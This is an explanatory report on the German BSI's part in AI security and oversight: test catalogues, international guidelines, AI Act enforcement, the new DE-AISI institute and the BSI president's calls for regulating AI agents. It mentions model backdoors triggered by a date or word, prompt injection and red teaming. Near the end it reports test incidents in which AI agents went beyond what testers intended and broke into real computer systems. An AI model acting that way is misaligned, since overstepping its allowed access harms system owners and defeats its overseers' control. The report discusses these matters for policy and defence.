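A separate catalogue deals with training data. The BSI's guide to generative AI indicates what a tester can look for: doubtful sources, gaps in the records, bias, and duplicates, which make a model more likely to reproduce a passage word for word. Good data make a backdoor less likely but do not protect a model from prompt injection, which happens after training.

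The BSI's catalogue for AI in the financial sector fits the agency's recommendation to the Bundestag to combine general security standards for all AI applications with specific ones for each industry. Lending is an example of why an industry might need its own standards. The BSI's 2023 guide lists credit decisions among the cases where a model's output should come with an explanation, so a tester would want to see the reasons for refusing credit.

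The reasons an AI system gives for its decisions may be misleading, though. In a 2025 paper described in BSI's *Artificial Intelligence*, the agency warned that explanations that software calculates after a model produces its result may not be reliable enough for assessing AI systems. A bank's system could therefore give convincing explanations but decide for other reasons. Passing an assessment also would not cover later versions of the model.

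Any test can miss a backdoor, because a model may misbehave only at a certain time or in response to a certain word. Alt and colleagues recommend that testers examine the whole system, including its connections to other software, and repeat the tests when researchers discover new attacks. For critical systems, they also suggest red teaming, in which testers act as attackers.

The BSI has more experience with narrower systems. Since 2019 it has worked with the German technical inspection associations (TÜV) on AI in transport, for example on whether a car still recognises a traffic sign that is dirty or damaged. Sign recognition is easier to test than a language model because a sign has one correct meaning, while users can ask a language model almost anything.

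Passing one of these catalogues is also separate from meeting the AI Act's binding requirements and from the model evaluations at DE-AISI.

### Guidelines with other countries

The BSI has co-signed several international guidelines on AI security, none of them binding. Kühn names the agencies that led three of them:

| Guideline | Led by | Meant for | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure AI system development (November 2023) | The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the US agency CISA | Providers of systems that use AI | Deal with risks at each stage of a system's life, and prepare for emergencies |
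| Engaging with AI (2024) | The Australian Cyber Security Centre | Organisations that use AI | Consider the main threats and ways to reduce them |
| Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach (2025) | ANSSI | Readers who need a general analysis of cyber risks | Secure AI systems and their supply chains, with the help of checklists |

The French-led document builds on the 2023 guidelines and pays more attention to suppliers. Suppliers matter because a purchased AI product often combines a model from one company, data from others and software libraries from many more.

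The cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries took up the same problem in 2025 with a shared plan for an AI "software bill of materials", a list of everything that went into a system. If researchers found a backdoor in a widely used model, an operator could look up which of its systems used that model. The G7 group has set out the minimum such a list should contain, and its next steps are to put the idea into practice.

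Two other joint papers cover specific uses of AI. The BSI and ANSSI wrote recommendations on AI coding assistants for both managers and developers, and in 2025 the BSI contributed to a set of principles for introducing AI into industrial IT.

These documents are voluntary, so their effect depends on whether organisations choose to follow them. The signatures show that the agencies agree, and the BSI's check of existing tools shows that developers could apply its advice on evasion attacks, but neither shows that organisations follow the guidance. Many small companies probably follow it only in part, since those in the BSI's basic security check fell far short of much simpler requirements. Large software makers' choices may matter more, because a safeguard built into an email assistant also protects customers who have never heard of the guidelines.

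## The BSI's part in German AI oversight

The BSI's guidance is voluntary, but the AI Act is binding, and German authorities can enforce it with fines and orders to withdraw a product. The BSI has only a small role in that enforcement. It can report suspected weaknesses in high-risk AI systems, and for now it decides which organisations may test biometric ones, but other authorities decide what happens to the systems.

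### Who enforces the AI Act

Section 2 of the KI-MIG, in Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), makes the Bundesnetzagentur the market surveillance authority for every AI system that the law does not assign to somebody else. The exceptions are large, and the EU keeps one important area for itself:

| AI systems or models | Supervisor |
|---|---|
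| Most AI systems | Bundesnetzagentur |
| AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices | The authority that already checks those products |
| AI directly connected with the regulated business of banks, insurers and other financial companies | BaFin, the financial regulator |
| High-risk systems for law enforcement, border control, courts and democratic processes | An independent chamber within the Bundesnetzagentur |
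| Systems that public bodies of the German states provide or use | Authorities of the states |
| General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots | The EU's AI Office |

The AI Office is part of the European Commission. It checks whether makers of general-purpose models meet their duties under the AI Act, as *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) explains. So the BSI can say publicly that it considers a model like Claude Mythos too dangerous, but the AI Act does not let it order the developer to change anything.

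The independent chamber consists of the Bundesnetzagentur's president and vice-presidents. It takes no instructions and reports to the Bundestag every year. D64 wanted a similar arrangement for the BSI. The BSI would have been an awkward choice to supervise police AI, because the Interior Ministry is responsible for both the BSI and the federal police.

The Bundesnetzagentur also handles complaints and runs a coordination centre under section 5. The centre helps other authorities with complex decisions when they ask, and tries to make sure they all interpret the Act the same way. It may involve the BSI but does not have to.

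The Bundesnetzagentur is short of staff for all this work. Moraht (2026) reported in August, in *Aufsicht ohne Aufseher*, that the government planned no additional posts for the agency's work on digital services and platforms, although the agency now enforces several new digital laws and has far fewer staff than it calculated it would need. The shortage makes the BSI's expertise more valuable to the agency, but it also makes delays in handling the BSI's warnings more likely.

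### The BSI's two tasks

Some biometric systems need an outside assessment before they go on sale. Under section 3, the BSI is the notifying authority for the organisations that carry out these assessments, while Germany's national accreditation body examines and monitors those organisations. The BSI can attach conditions to an organisation's authorisation, limit it in time or reserve the right to revoke it. The authorisation takes effect only if neither the European Commission nor another EU country objects.

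The other task, in section 10, covers the cybersecurity of all high-risk systems. When the BSI suspects that a system does not meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, it informs the responsible market surveillance authority. It also works with the Bundesnetzagentur to write common specifications for testing whether systems meet these requirements, and works on the EU's guidelines and technical standards. BaFin writes its own test specifications for the financial sector, but needs the agreement of both agencies.

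The BSI may not keep either task, because the KI-MIG assigns them to the market surveillance authority that Germany has to name under the Cyber Resilience Act. The BSI does the work only until Germany names that authority, which it had not done when the KI-MIG appeared in July 2026. The BSI is the obvious candidate, since it already certifies products and deals with software flaws every day. But if the government chose another body, the BSI would lose both tasks without any change to the KI-MIG.

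The temporary arrangement also leaves a gap in the rules on fines. A testing organisation that fails to give its notifying authority the required information can be fined up to 50,000 euros. But the clause on who may impose the fine refers to the future authority and does not mention the BSI as its stand-in, so the organisation could dispute a fine from the BSI.

The AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of its high-risk rules, including those on biometrics. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, with the rules for biometric systems starting by 2 December 2027 at the latest. According to a document the Bundestag published in early 2026, the proposal is meant to tie the start date to the availability of technical standards or other help for companies. The BSI and the Bundesnetzagentur can write their test specifications before the rules apply, but manufacturers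 do not have to meet the requirements until then.

### A flaw in a face recognition system

Suppose the high-risk rules apply and a football club uses face recognition to spot banned visitors at its stadium. BSI specialists suspect that glasses with a certain printed pattern make the software mistake a banned visitor for someone else. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to withstand this kind of manipulation.

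The BSI informs the Bundesnetzagentur, which is responsible because the club is a private organisation. The Bundesnetzagentur then considers whether to act. It can demand documents, inspect the software remotely through a programming interface, and order the manufacturer to repair the product or take it off the market. Afterwards it must tell the BSI the result.

The Bundesnetzagentur might also decide to do nothing, and the KI-MIG gives the BSI no way to overrule it. The BSI could still use its older power to warn the public. This would pressure the manufacturer, but if the BSI issued the warning before the repair, banned visitors could also learn from it which glasses to buy.

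If the federal police also used the software at a railway station, the BSI would report the flaw to the independent chamber. If the Bavarian police used it, the report would go to an authority chosen under Bavarian law. Three supervisors could then reach different conclusions about the same product, the kind of problem the coordination centre is supposed to prevent.

The BSI has more control over the organisation that tested the software. If the testers approved the software without trying any such manipulation, the BSI could revoke their authorisation, provided it had reserved that right. This might improve future tests but would not repair the cameras at the stadium.

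### What the BSI told the Bundestag

In its *Stellungnahme des Bundesamtes für Sicherheit in der Informationstechnik zur öffentlichen Anhörung* (2026), written for a hearing of the digital committee on 23 March, the BSI welcomed the draft law and the Bundesnetzagentur's leading role. It called the cooperation between the two agencies the core of the draft, said the arrangement made the best use of its expertise, and did not ask for a larger role.

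This is a milder tone than the BSI took on its other powers, when it asked for permission to scan the German internet and for protection against instructions on software flaws. The KI-MIG suits the BSI in some ways, because BSI specialists can concentrate on technical questions while the Bundesnetzagentur has to argue with manufacturers and defend its orders in court. But the BSI depends on another agency to act on what it finds.

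The statement makes the BSI's position sound firmer than it is under the enacted law. It describes the biometrics and cybersecurity tasks as the BSI's own and does not mention that they might pass to another authority. It also calls the common test specifications binding, a word section 10 does not use. The specifications will probably guide the testing authorities, while manufacturers have to comply with the AI Act itself.

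For the future, the BSI asked only that market surveillance under the KI-MIG connect smoothly with market surveillance under the Cyber Resilience Act. A networked camera with face recognition could fall under both laws. Without coordination, its manufacturer might have to answer to two authorities about the same flaw.

### The AI Safety and Security Institute

Germany cannot regulate the most powerful general-purpose models by itself, but its government still needs to know what they can do. The National Security Council, chaired by Chancellor Friedrich Merz, decided on 8 June 2026 to set up DE-AISI for this purpose. Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) reports that the institute is to pool the state's capacity to analyse modern AI models and to exchange information with similar institutes abroad. Germany had endorsed an international statement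 supporting such institutes at a meeting in Seoul more than two years earlier.

The government moved faster after the decision. The institute was already working in early August, and the Digital and Interior Ministries officially launched it in Berlin on 31 August. For now it is a "virtual" institution that relies on existing capacity at the BSI and the Bundesnetzagentur.

The BSI is responsible for security and the Bundesnetzagentur for safety. According to invest-in.berlin's *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026), they examine leading models together, above all for cyber risks and increasingly for the risk that people lose control of powerful systems. The BSI's role follows from its other work, but the Bundesnetzagentur's is more surprising because that agency is better known for regulating electricity, gas and telecommunications networks than for studying how AI models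 behave.

DE-AISI advises the government and exchanges findings with its counterparts in Britain and France and with the AI Office. It cannot fine anyone or order a model off the market. In a second phase, the government wants it to cover more subjects and have more capacity. Under some proposals, it would also cover the risk that AI helps people make biological or chemical weapons.

Much of the plan for that phase is undecided, including the institute's legal form and location. Saarland has campaigned for Saarbrücken, where the BSI already has its AI specialists. Pralle and colleagues prefer Berlin because the institute would be close to the ministries it advises. They also suggest a state-owned limited company, which could pay experts more than an ordinary authority can if parliament gave it the necessary exemptions. Most German funding proposals range from 60 million to at least 75 million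 euros a year, similar to the 66 million pounds the UK's institute receives.

### Whether developers will share their models

To assess a model before its release, DE-AISI needs access to the model and often confidential information from its developer. It cannot force the developer to provide either, so it depends on the developer's cooperation.

Pralle and colleagues argue that the present arrangement could discourage developers, because both agencies behind the institute have enforcement powers elsewhere. If a developer showed DE-AISI a weakness in an unreleased model, the Bundesnetzagentur might use this information to ask the Commission to act. It can make such a request when it needs help with its own market surveillance.

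The BSI answers that the institute is not there to regulate or carry out market surveillance. That is true of the institute, but it does not determine what the two agencies may do with the information once they have it. Section 9 of the KI-MIG strengthens the developers' concern, because it allows the authorities that enforce the AI Act to exchange business secrets when their tasks strictly require it, and to use them in their proceedings. It makes no exception for what their staff learn while working for DE-AISI.

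The BSI itself is the smaller worry, since its few powers under the KI-MIG are aimed at testing organisations, not developers. Developers may also hesitate because the Interior Ministry is one of the institute's two founders, and an unreleased model that is very good at finding software flaws would interest the police and the intelligence services. People who report software flaws to the BSI already have a similar fear.

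Pralle and colleagues suggest that DE-AISI should pass only general findings to the BSI and the Bundesnetzagentur, without details about individual developers. That would work well for a separate institute, but it is hard while the same two agencies provide DE-AISI's core, unless the staff who test models stay apart from those who enforce the law and a written rule forbids the testers to pass on what they learn.

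Even a strict separation would not guarantee access. The UK's institute has no regulatory powers, yet it has also had difficulty getting access to models before release. Developers have commercial and security reasons to keep an unreleased model to themselves. The objection is therefore a good argument for a clear legal barrier, but it gives little reason to expect that the barrier alone would give Germany access to the models.

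### Plattner's views on regulation

Plattner's best-known remarks on AI rules seem to conflict. In February 2025 she spoke at the Munich Security Conference on a panel with Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, Kent Walker of Google and Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry. BSI's *Munich Security Conference* (2025) summarises her message as a warning that legal regulation must not hinder progress and innovation.

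Her own words were more balanced than that summary. She called an effective regulatory framework "imperative" and said it should enable countries to benefit from AI. She argued that countries that failed to use new technology would face economic decline and then serious social problems. She also described technology as a third source of power alongside the economy and security, because the same AI can improve a business process or control a drone.

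On 22 October 2026, news agencies reported on an interview Plattner had given to the magazine *Der Spiegel*. According to Unternehmen-Heute's *BSI kritisiert KI-Anbieter für laxen Umgang mit IT-Sicherheit*, she said that AI companies, including all the big providers in the United States and China, paid far too little attention to the security of their systems and lacked the seriousness to prevent problems. She said they had to stop their products from carrying out uncontrolled attacks or they might become liable for the consequences.

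Plattner was reacting to a series of security incidents involving AI agents. PRIF Blog's *Wenn KI sich verselbständigt* (2026) describes several from the middle of the year, in which AI systems went beyond what their testers had intended and got into real computer systems. Developers train such systems to solve problems independently, and in these tests the systems did so in ways nobody had planned or wanted. The blog warns that the consequences could be far greater if similar systems became part of critical infrastructure or military decision-making. The incidents support Plattner's demand for better control of AI agents, although they do not show that every big provider is equally careless.

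Plattner wanted regulation to go further than voluntary commitments or promises to be a bit more careful. Three weeks earlier, President Trump and about two dozen representatives of the technology industry had signed an agreement of this kind. Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *Trump setzt bei KI-Unternehmen auf unverbindliche Selbstregulation* (2026) objected that the agreement was not binding and left the companies to agree on security standards among themselves.

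She said that the usual political instruments would not be enough and that the rules had to start with the technology. It should be clear what kind of AI each agent is, who owns it, who gave it its task and what it may do. This is close to the zero trust approach in the BSI's guidance. For example, an agent might carry a digitally signed identity, and a company's server could refuse any agent without one.

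Such rules would help most with agents from law-abiding companies. A victim could quickly find out whose agent had broken in and who should pay for the damage. Identifying agents would not alone have prevented the incidents in the tests, since the testers already knew whose models they were running. In those cases, limits on what an agent may do matter more, but only if a technical barrier enforces them. Criminals who run a freely available model on their own computers would ignore the rules, although servers that turn away unidentified agents would make their work harder.

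Her two positions are compatible. In 2025 she asked for an effective framework that leaves room for innovation, and a rule that agents must be identifiable leaves plenty of room. Her view of the companies changed after their agents started breaking into other people's systems. The interview is harder to reconcile with the paper she had co-written in July 2026, which called for a much simpler and leaner AI Act. She could want less paperwork for ordinary companies that use AI and stricter rules for the few that build the most powerful agents. That combination would be sensible, but it depends on which parts of the Act she would cut.

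Plattner also asked for a body that checks whether companies follow the new rules. In November, the German technical inspection associations similarly called for independent tests of the most advanced AI models instead of relying on trust in their manufacturers, according to manage it's *Frontier-KI*. The associations have an interest in this because testing is their business.

None of the existing bodies quite fits the job she described. The AI Office already enforces binding duties on the makers of general-purpose models, but Plattner wants new rules for autonomous agents. The Bundesnetzagentur supervises AI systems in Germany, but many of the companies she criticised develop their agents abroad. DE-AISI works on the right technical subject but has no enforcement power. Giving it that power would make it the kind of regulator that developers are reluctant to trust with unreleased models.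 The BSI would face the same problem if it took on the job while still providing half of the institute's core.
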